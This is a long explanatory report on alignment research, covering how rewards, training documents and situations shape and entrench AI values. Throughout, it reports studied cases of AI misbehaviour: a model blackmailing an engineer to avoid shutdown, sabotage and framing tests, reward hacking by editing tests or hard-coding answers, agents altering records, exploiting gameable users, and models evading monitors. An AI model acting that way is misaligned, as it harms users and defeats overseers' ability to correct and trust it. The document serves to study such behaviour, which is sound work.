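The second model has no inner caregiver. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao ask which behaviour survives when people repeatedly copy the agents that please them and discard the rest.

Suppose many copies of one agent form a lineage. In each generation, every copy must choose between finishing its task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards the same choice for every copy. Copies that made that choice leave, say, two copies each, and the rest leave none. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and observing the rule in the other 20 percent.

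A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which pays off 80 percent of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five generations on average. A lineage that sends a share f of its copies to the task grows by a factor of 2f in a task generation and 2(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

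0.8 · log(2f) + 0.2 · log(2(1 − f))

This is highest at f = 0.8, where the split matches the environment's frequencies. One copy then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent.

| Share choosing the task | Chance that one copy succeeds | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.05 |
| 100% | 80% | extinct at the first conduct generation |

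Growth regret is the best possible growth rate minus the lineage's own. It differs from the regret used to choose maze levels. At 95 percent, the regret is 0.14, so the lineage shrinks by about 13 percent relative to the best one each generation. Even a regret of 0.01 leaves it 37 percent as large as the best lineage after 100 generations.

Matching is best for the lineage because all copies share the same risk. If each copy faced an independent draw, as when each serves a different customer with different views, the lineage would do best if every copy always chose the task. If the draw is shared in only half of all generations, the best share of copies choosing the task is 0.88. The optimum also changes if copies that choose wrongly still leave some descendants. The 80/20 rule therefore depends on a rather harsh form of selection, in which every draw is shared and copies that choose wrongly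 leave no descendants. The persistence results that follow concern a learner designed to match frequencies.

### Fixed weights and learned tradeoffs

Designers seldom know in advance how often people will want the task done and how often they will want the rule kept. Brennan, Lo and Zhao compare three ways of handling this uncertainty.

The task-only policy always does the task, so a sandbox that scores only the task favours it over every alternative. The policy disappears in the first conduct generation outside the sandbox.

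The fixed-weight policy gives each objective a permanent weight. Its probability of doing the task is

σ(θ_T · u_T − θ_C · u_C)

where u_T is how much is at stake in the task, u_C is how much is at stake in the rule, the θs are the weights, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Any positive weight on the task gives every rule a price. If the task is valuable enough, the agent will almost certainly break the rule, even one that people never want broken.

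The learned policy counts. If a situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task in k of them, the policy does the task there with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β stand for its leanings before it had any experience. With both set to 1, an agent that has seen the task rewarded 8 times out of 10 chooses it 75 percent of the time. The stakes don't appear in the formula, so a more valuable task can't buy a violation. When the counts come from human judgments, Brennan, Lo and Zhao call the process socialization.

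The simulation covered 144 situations, including 60 in which people never reward the task. The best possible fixed weights left a regret of 0.074 per generation. The learned policy's regret was 0.005 after 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation. The learned policy did better on average, but in 20 of the 60 situations without rewards, it still broke the rule more often than the fixed-weight policy.

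### How long the lesson lasts

Now suppose an agent has met a situation n_H times among people who never reward the task there, and its developers then move it to a sandbox that always does. After n encounters in the sandbox, it breaks the rule with probability

(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

With α = β = 1, this reaches one half exactly when n = n_H, so a hundred lessons in good conduct take a hundred contrary lessons to reverse.

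The first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter, the median wait is about √(2 · n_H · log 2), or 12 encounters after a hundred lessons and 37 after a thousand. If the evaluator checks 100 copies at once, the median wait after a thousand lessons is about 4 encounters. An agent can therefore keep its general disposition for a long time and still do the forbidden thing early on, which matters when even one violation is unacceptable.

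The protection comes entirely from the agent's long memory. If a learner instead moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the environment rewarded last, seven sandbox encounters reverse its disposition, even after unlimited socialization. The lesson then lasts only as long as the learner keeps going back to the people who taught it. A long memory also preserves bad lessons, so an agent that starts in the sandbox needs about as many human lessons as it had sandbox encounters to undo what it learned there.

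### When a prohibition does better

The counting learner never completely stops breaking a rule. If it starts with α = β = 1 and an evaluator checks one copy each time, it averages 4.5 violations over 139 encounters with a situation where people never reward the task. A designer can cut that average to 0.014 by giving the learner an initial leaning equivalent to 10,000 earlier lessons. A prohibition cuts it to zero by removing the option altogether, and the sandbox has no effect on the prohibition.

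But designers can be wrong about what people want. Suppose people reward the forbidden action 5 percent of the time. The prohibition then ends the lineage the first time this happens, after 20 encounters on average. In a deployment of 100 copies, the chance of surviving 139 encounters is 0.92 for the unbiased learner and 0.001 for the strongly biased one, about the same as for the prohibition. A prohibition is the better choice when the designer is sure of the rule, especially if one violation would end the whole deployment. When people's judgments are mixed or changing, the agent should be free to learn them.

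*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) simulates a small world in which people get thirsty and a "child" network can either bring them water or continue a task that earns it reward. During the child's upbringing, a "mother" network blocks harmful choices, and the child learns to score how acceptable each action is for the other person. Updates from the child's own reward cannot change this scoring. After the mother leaves, the child may choose only among actions that score at least one half, if there are any.

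The veto matters because a large enough reward can override softer mechanisms, as it can override fixed weights. If the child multiplied its own reward by the acceptability score, an action with a score of 0.2 and a reward of 100 would beat one with a score of 1 and a reward of 10. Protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The guarantee requires a fixed definition of harm, a correct model of what each action leads to, and safeguards on later learning that the child cannot remove. Balogh has no general result on whether a child that could switch off the mechanism would choose to keep it.

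### Small networks with and without a record

Counting is easy to analyse, but neural networks don't keep counts, so Brennan, Lo and Zhao trained small networks, with two layers of 32 units, in the same 144 situations. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by REINFORCE to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on each new observation, and others also replayed their whole history. All of them spent 20,000 generations among people and then 3,000 in the sandbox.

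The predicting network with full replay behaved much like the counting learner. After 21 sandbox encounters per situation, it broke the rules people never want broken 12 percent of the time, against 13 percent for the counter. Without replay, the predicting network was above 97 percent after three or four encounters. Longer socialization helped only the network that kept its record:

| Human lessons per situation | Sandbox encounters to reversal, full replay | Without replay |
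|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 139 | 129 | 1 |
| 1,389 | 1,197 | 1 |

The REINFORCE network with full replay retained the rules even better, obeying them almost perfectly throughout the sandbox phase. But it was worse at applying them in new situations. Before any sandbox phase, the researchers tested the networks by raising the value of the task to twice the highest level used in training. The REINFORCE network's probability of breaking a rule it had always kept was 0.69, compared with 0.09 for the predicting network with full replay. A lesson can therefore resist retraining and still fail in unfamiliar situations, so the two are best tested separately.

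Giving a network more information about the rules didn't reliably help either. One predicting network without replay received an extra input marking the situations where people never reward the task. At the same high stakes, it broke the rule with probability 0.43, compared with 0.08 for the same kind of network without that input.

### An environment made of rewards

Brennan, Lo and Zhao conclude that alignment depends on environments as well as objectives, but "socialization" in their human environment works by rewarding conduct. In the network experiments, the human environment and the sandbox contain the same 144 situations at the same frequencies and differ only in how often each action earns a reward. In this report's terms, the researchers changed the reward function and held the situations fixed.

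Both models therefore show that reward can have a lasting effect, provided that the learner carries an accurate copy of the reward or a full record of it. Neither has a comparison group that learned good conduct from a detour or a well-chosen curriculum, so they can't show whether arranged situations would have had a stronger or weaker lasting effect. A teacher who controls situations could still use the second model's result by deciding how often the learner returns to places where good conduct is rewarded.

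### What language models would have to show

The first model would carry over only if a language model had an internal estimate of what people approve of, and that estimate kept steering its learning after human feedback stopped. The estimate would also have to stay accurate while the language model optimised against it. The collapses that He and colleagues found suggest that this last condition would be hard to meet.

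The second model's prediction is easier to check. It implies that more training in good conduct should make that conduct harder to undo, but the existing evidence suggests the opposite. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the more deeply they had aligned a model, the faster it returned to its earlier behaviour when they fine-tuned it in the opposite direction. They attribute this "rebound" to the pre-training text being vastly larger than the alignment data. In their theory, a small amount of further training changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as the weaker of two joined springs stretches further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples and proposes that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions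 do most to revive the old behaviour.

Forgetting alone doesn't explain rebound, because a forgetful learner in the second model gains little from deeper socialization but isn't harmed by it. Either language models have some property that the counting rule lacks, such as the pull of pre-training, or the two studies differ in some condition that matters, with replay an obvious candidate.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao propose training an open-weight language model on tasks that conflict with a rule, first with human judgments and then in a sandbox, and also in the reverse order. They would vary the length of each phase, what the model learns to predict or maximise, and whether it replays its history. They would then count the sandbox lessons needed for a first violation and for a full reversal, and raise the task's value beyond any level used in training. To test the effect of arranging situations,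 the experiment would need one more group of models, which earned the same rewards for conduct in differently chosen situations before entering the same sandbox.

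## Choosing what a language model reads and practises on

A language model learns from text before it practises anything, so its trainers have more ways to choose its situations than the designer of a simulated street does. They usually train it in four stages.

- Pre-training: trainers choose the text in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word).
- Fine-tuning on synthetic documents: the model goes on predicting tokens, now in articles, stories and reports that other models have written to teach it something. Researchers call this midtraining when it comes between pre-training and the later stages.
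- Fine-tuning on dialogues: the model imitates the assistant's side of sample conversations. Trainers choose both the user's message and the correct reply.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes its own replies and receives rewards for them. Trainers choose the user's request, the available tools and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and they choose the reward separately.

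Only the last stage lets a trainer change the situation and leave the reward alone. Most of the evidence comes from the other three.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a single fault at several of these stages. In a fictional test, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that it is about to be shut down, and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*. Two companion tests tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

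The researchers trace the fault to Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in a setting unlike those chats, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this view, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

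The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of temptations closely resembling those in the test, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted them. Misaligned behaviour, averaged over the three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then had the model write new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to reject deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The model resisted temptation in these responses too, but discussed its ethics and values in more of them. Training on the best set of new responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

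| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks it through. One user, who defends a power grid against ransomware, asks whether software should be allowed to take more drastic action without human approval. These conversations resemble the test much less than the near-copies do, but they worked as well as the largest set of near-copies with about 1/28 as many tokens.

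The gain came mostly from the quality of the replies rather than the choice of dilemmas. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers kept the same dilemmas but left out this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

The researchers did reduce misalignment further by placing an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training. They explain that this instruction normally makes the model behave worse, so the training gave it examples of behaving well under pressure.

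The advice dataset also generalized better. Training on near-copies of the test didn't improve the model's results on a broader automated assessment, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but a low score is weak evidence about the values of the two models that practised on near-copies of it.

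### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues then tried teaching the constitution through synthetic documents. Some discussed it in the style of blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, and they described the characters' reasons and feelings. Many of the stories showed an AI calmly handling an ordinary difficult conversation, and they weren't about blackmail.

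A large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This result comes from a different test and starting point, so it can't be compared directly with the fall from 22 percent. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters. They suspect that portraying something like good mental health helps, but allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

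Models that had learned the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less, which suggests that they had adopted it to some extent and not just memorised it. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully identified with the character in the documents.

To test whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model. All four had general fine-tuning, and three were also trained on the constitutional documents. The researchers then put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in actively behaving well. However, the rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, so the experiment only shows that the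 gains survive further training in a compatible direction. That is a much easier condition than training that rewards something else.

### The same requests in different surroundings

In one Anthropic experiment, Kutasov and colleagues came close to changing only the situation. They used reinforcement learning to train an early version of the model that became Sonnet 4 on harmful requests and attempts to trick it into complying. Most of these requests originally came with no system prompt or a short, simple one. The researchers left the users' messages unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied, complicated system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation.

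Mixing these altered versions in with the plain chats made the model improve faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. It is safer to rely on the post's results section, which describes a small but significant improvement in the rate of progress, than on its introduction, which says this training "substantially reduced" misalignment.

This result may have the same cause as the video game agent's habit of running right. In the original training, every lesson in refusing took place in a plain chat window, much as every coin was at the end wall. A model could earn the same reward by learning either "refuse harmful requests" or "refuse harmful requests in plain chats". Adding tools that served no purpose separated the two rules. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers tested only the outcome.

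It is less clear that the reward stayed fixed. Kutasov and colleagues call the environments variants of the same core ones, but they don't state that the scoring was identical. Some of the new system prompts tried to describe circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. If the grader took those prompts into account, it might have rewarded a reply that it would have penalised in a plain chat. The reward clearly stayed fixed only if the grader ignored them, which would have taught the model to refuse in spite of a plausible excuse.

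The experiment also changed tools and system prompts together, so either might account for the gain. The theory of trait selection predicts that the added variety would favour reward-seeking too, and these tests might not show whether it did. The experiment is still the best evidence here that changing only a language model's surroundings can improve how its good conduct generalizes, but the effect was modest and it is uncertain how well the reward was controlled.

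Other researchers choose the scenarios and the rewards together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios with rewards for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in subjects not used in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. That is a stronger practical result than the one with the unused tools, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the scenarios.

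### The same lesson after different reading

In the mazes, two goals fit the training levels equally well, and something about the learner determined which one it adopted. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control that factor by choosing what a model reads before fine-tuning. A model specification, like a constitution, is a document that describes how a model should behave.

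Researchers wrote two specifications that explained the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One attributed the preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other to a love of American things. The researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents based on a different specification, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability specification favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

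Li and colleagues then applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced. Their specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on documents about the specification and then on simple conversations cut misaligned behaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. With enough of those conversations, however, the second model matched the version trained on documents.

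Li and colleagues compared a specification that only listed five rules with one that also explained the values behind each rule and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule into an excuse for harm. In one model, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with the explanations and to 12 percent with the subrules.

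Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and asked a sharper question. Documents praising America could make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learned from the cheese. To separate these effects, let T be how strongly a model shows the value, and compute

[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

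The first bracket is the documents' effect when the model also trains on the cheese conversations, and the second is their effect when it doesn't. A positive difference means the documents changed what the model learned from those conversations. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a difference of 16 percentage points for America but none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo showed 20 points for affordability but none for America. The steering seems real in some models, but it is much less dependable than it appeared in the original demonstration.

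### Documents against examples

Baines and colleagues also built a larger test in an invented world, where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter, under which work goes to the qualified crews that have had the least, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained each model first on documents about one type of dispatcher, then on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same crew.

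When the two principles later conflicted, a model that had read 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, mixed with as much general text, chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time. A model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the cheapest crew was the correct answer and the charter required a different one. The rate at which the charter model chose the charter's crew fell to 13 percent. Its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and about as strong a stated preference for following rules as before.

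The documents had therefore determined how the model interpreted ambiguous training examples, but a few clear examples outweighed them. This is a reasonable way to treat evidence, but it is inconvenient for a trainer because a real training set may easily contain a few bad examples. The result is somewhat less stark in Li and colleagues' setting. When Baines and colleagues trained one Qwen model on data that included 2 percent opposing examples, misaligned behaviour rose to 31 percent with the documents and 65 percent without them.

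The effect of reading about the charter also depended on how the model then practised. In a separate Gemma model, it raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model went on to imitate ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when the model learned the same task by reinforcement learning without reasoning before it answered. Versions that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. The reward fitted both principles, so the documents only had to settle which one the model followed, and they mostly failed to. Baines and colleagues used one training run for most comparisons, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

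### What pre-training text says about AI

The same idea applies at the start of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AIs behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text contained about AI. One version left out most discussion of AI. Two others added invented documents, about 1 percent of the text, in which AIs chose either the decent or the harmful course and explained why.

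The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the harmful one. They had based the documents on scenarios drawn from articles, and kept a second set of scenarios, drawn from textbooks, out of the training text.

| Text about AI | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
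| Stories of harmful choices added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of decent choices added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Training on the documents only in the last 1 percent of initial training gave most of the benefit. After further training on dialogues and on people's preferences between answers, a model trained this way chose harmfully 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for one trained on the documents throughout. When a prompt told the trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate of harmful choices was 9 percent for those trained with the decent stories and 34 percent for those trained with ordinary text.

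These small models answered two-option questions and had no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addressed some of these limits by training a model about the size of o4-mini on part of the same document collection, then putting it through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the decent stories still improved the model's answers and the harmful ones still worsened them, but the effects were smaller. In realistic tests with tools, neither set of stories made a significant difference on average.

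Surprisingly, in the chat tests, models that had read the harmful stories did about as well as models that had read the decent ones, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that the stories may have made alignment more prominent in the model, which then learned good conduct more readily from later training. If so, a trainer can't assume that a model picks up the value a story recommends, because it may learn only that the subject is important.

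### Training a character

In character training, developers describe the kind of agent a model should be, then train the model until it behaves as if it always had that description in front of it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues used this method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) to make models cautious with their own money, on the theory that a misaligned but cautious AI would accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of attempting a risky rebellion.

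Their target was a specific degree of caution. An agent values a gain of x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

and chooses the option with the highest average u. A certain $40 is worth −0.67, and a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth −0.68, so the agent takes the $40. It should still accept a good bet. A 75 percent chance of $600 is worth about −0.25, far better than a certain $5 at −0.95.

The model first answers an open-ended question about a decision under uncertainty. A frozen copy of the same model, with the description of the character in its prompt, then computes the probability that it would have written each token of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. None of the training questions used the benchmark's format, a menu of gambles with numerical odds.

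For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained other models directly on the benchmark's format. They then tested both kinds of model on disguised decisions, for example by embedding them in larger tasks or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the benchmark-trained models. For two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. The Qwen figures are for the best of twelve versions, and typical Qwen versions absorbed the character much less fully than the Gemma ones did.

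Descriptions of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("whenever a decision touches my resources, I start by…") in all four models. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The experiments did not test what happens when later rewards conflict with the character.

Every version practised on the same 960 questions, so the questions can't have caused the differences between descriptions. The value came from the frozen copy, which in effect graded every token. This is closer to detailed feedback than to a well-chosen situation, by the definitions used here.

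### Stating a value and arranging for it

Most of the methods above tell the model what to value, whereas nobody tells a meerkat pup that scorpions are worth subduing. The constitutional documents describe good conduct and the reasons for it, Li and colleagues' specifications name affordability or America as things to value, and the advice dataset supplies finished replies. These methods are closer to the language Turing wanted for instructing a child machine than to Dewey's surroundings. Their success is good evidence that text can shape a model's values, but much weaker evidence that circumstances can.

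Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in documents the models read. Reading about those two clauses raised how often one model followed them from 19 to 53 percent, and another from 26 to 37 percent. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that worked through cases under the clauses with general descriptions of following them, so some of the apparent effect of reading about a value is imitation of examples in the text.

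Tice and colleagues gave their filtered model no statement of good values and no example of a good choice. On scenarios from articles, it still made harmful choices 14 percentage points less often than the model with ordinary text. The filtering wasn't purely a change of circumstances, though, because it removed many descriptions of AIs behaving badly, which a model can imitate just as it can imitate good examples.

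Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why models learn a constitution better from documents than from dialogues, and they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. Their tests can also miss faults. In a later set of simulated workplaces, Anthropic found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

They also say that none of these methods replaces good reinforcement learning. They don't expect documents or advice to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, and they think the rewards themselves must be consistent with the constitution. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives some support to this caution. Its documents changed what a model said about reward hacking but did not prevent broad misalignment once the model had learned to hack from a flawed reward.

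## When rewards and situations pull apart: experiments with language models

In most experiments so far, the rewards favoured the conduct the trainers wanted, or were at least compatible with it. But real rewards are often faulty. Automatic tests may accept a program that doesn't work, and users may give high ratings to flattery. Training on such rewards strengthens bad conduct, unless the model's surroundings or earlier training counteract it.

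### Users who reward bad advice

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users. The reward was another language model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be with each reply. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could please them, and the other half preferred sound advice. One gameable user was an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin and hoped for encouragement.

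A separate judge rated how far each reply exploited the user, and the researchers then computed

(average exploitation of gameable users) − (average exploitation of other users)

A model that gives everyone bad advice scores near zero. A model that picks out the users who will reward bad advice scores high.

| Setting | The chatbot's role | Sign that a user is gameable | Correlation of model size with exploitation |
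|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | therapist | a description in the prompt | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | general assistant | the user's writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | general assistant | the user's writing style | +0.72 |

These are rank correlations, so a value of 1 would mean that each larger model exploited users more than every smaller one, and −1 would mean the reverse. Larger models were therefore safer as therapists and more dangerous as general assistants, although Therapy Talk and Action Advice both involve users considering something harmful.

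The rewards allowed harm in all three settings but didn't require it. In Therapy Talk, the larger models earned high ratings with mostly harmless replies. In both advice settings, a reply that asked the user a question tended to get a higher rating, whether or not it encouraged the harmful plan.

To find out what caused the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in three steps until it resembled Therapy Talk. First they told the chatbot that it was a therapist, which was enough to remove the tendency of larger models to exploit users more than smaller ones did. Adding a description of the user as vulnerable made only a small and unreliable difference. When they also gave both kinds of user messages the same style, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem to be better at using cues. They respond more cautiously to a stated role, but they also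 notice when users sound desperate for approval, and learn to exploit it.

The therapist role doesn't cleanly test the effect of the situation. The researchers also told the model scoring the replies that the chatbot was a therapist, so the simulated users may have begun to reward different things. The change in writing style is a better test of the situation alone.

Earlier safety training mattered too. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no chat or safety training exploited users in Therapy Talk about as much as the smallest chat models did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does, and each model wrote 3,000 replies during training, half of them to gameable users. A model that encouraged harm in one reply out of a thousand would have done so with gameable users only once or twice in the whole run.

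This protection is hard to measure in advance. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no selective exploitation for the first half of its training, then showed more of it than the two smallest models. Most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would become exploitative. A sycophancy test did predict it in Action Advice, where models could earn more reward by telling users what they wanted to hear.

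### A constitution against a reward for cheating

Programmers usually check code by running tests, and a model rewarded for passing them can cheat. It can write the expected answers into the program, edit the tests, or make the program exit before any test runs. ImpossibleBench, a collection of programming problems, makes this kind of reward hacking easy to count. Its tests contradict the problem descriptions, so no correct program can pass, and a model that passes has cheated.

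In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether character training would hold up when cheating was rewarded. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. They used documents, sample answers and rewards for following the constitution. They then trained the resulting models and the original with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

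On one set of impossible problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. A model taught a constitution that presented its rules simply as assigned went from 0.5 to 52 percent. Another, whose constitution derived the rules from a broader value, loyalty to American interests, ended at 13 percent. Repeat runs varied so much that Khursheed and colleagues don't count the difference between the two taught models as real, and the two constitutions did about equally well on their other tests. The results therefore don't show that giving reasons for a rule protects it.

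Coding practice alone did not produce this much cheating. When Khursheed and colleagues trained the two taught models on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat on, they cheated at rates of 0.5 and 6.4 percent on the same problems.

Some of the teaching lasted. Another test uses short written tasks with crude scoring rules, such as a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful". Even after being rewarded for cheating at code, the taught models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model did.

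The researchers also mixed continued lessons in the constitution into the coding practice, so that the lessons made up about a quarter of the text the models produced. This didn't reduce cheating on the impossible coding problems. But on the written tasks, the two taught models cheated 26 and 24 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for both when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead. The lessons were single questions and answers, and they helped only on tasks of the same form. One would expect this pattern if a model learns to refuse harmful requests only in plain chats.

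Another part of the study rewarded breaking the constitution's rule against harm. The taught models wrote an argument that their rules did not apply before 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model. They apparently retained the rule but had learned to interpret it narrowly. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for such arguments during training. But on one of the two sets of impossible coding problems, monitors caught a smaller share of the taught models' cheats than of the original model's. The taught models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

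This was a severe test, since every coding task in training allowed cheating. It also involved only one, fairly small model. More of the teaching might last if a developer's tasks only occasionally allowed cheating.

### Lessons that later training washes out

Khursheed and colleagues cite three other results from 2026 in which lessons from documents held up poorly. One is the trading dispatcher of Baines and colleagues, which mostly stopped following its charter after 2 percent of its training examples favoured the cheapest crew. With those examples, the model also followed the charter less often as the extra cost of the charter's crew rose, whereas without them the extra cost made little difference. The same share of contrary examples also weakened the profit motive in a model that had read about profit, which chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time instead of 92 percent.

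Later training can outweigh earlier training without opposing it. In the second result, OpenAI tested the effect of training models on stories about good and bad AI conduct. Later training on reasoning tasks improved the models' conduct on every chat test except the one for blackmail, regardless of which stories they had been trained on, and this effect was larger than that of the stories.

Values taught by reward may withstand later training better than values taught by documents. Khursheed and colleagues report that the models Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded for beneficial traits later resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models trained with the same amount of computing. But nobody has taught the same value by documents and by rewards, then applied the same opposing reward to both sets of models.

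The third result, from Jose and Stastny, is about the side effects of learning to cheat. It is most informative when compared with a method that changes the prompt during training.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

A model that learns one narrow bad habit often behaves worse in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code without disclosing it have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

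In 2025, two teams independently proposed a remedy called inoculation prompting. The trainer leaves the bad examples or rewards unchanged but adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally picks up both habits. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect.

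The learning rule from the first section suggests why this could work. Its last factor depends on π(a | s), the probability of the behaviour in the current state, and the prompt is part of that state. For a simple choice between options, the push towards the chosen one is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 after a plain question and 0.95 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The push is then about 20 times weaker with the instruction (0.05 compared with 0.99). Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general.

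They tested this by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. The effect was weaker with a matching character who spoke in capitals. They also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced broad misconduct after training on three narrow datasets, and the models still learned the narrow habits.

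*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used the method against reward hacking. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would fail on every other input, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same programs without that request. In most of their experiments, the instructions that best brought out the bad behaviour before training also worked best as inoculations.

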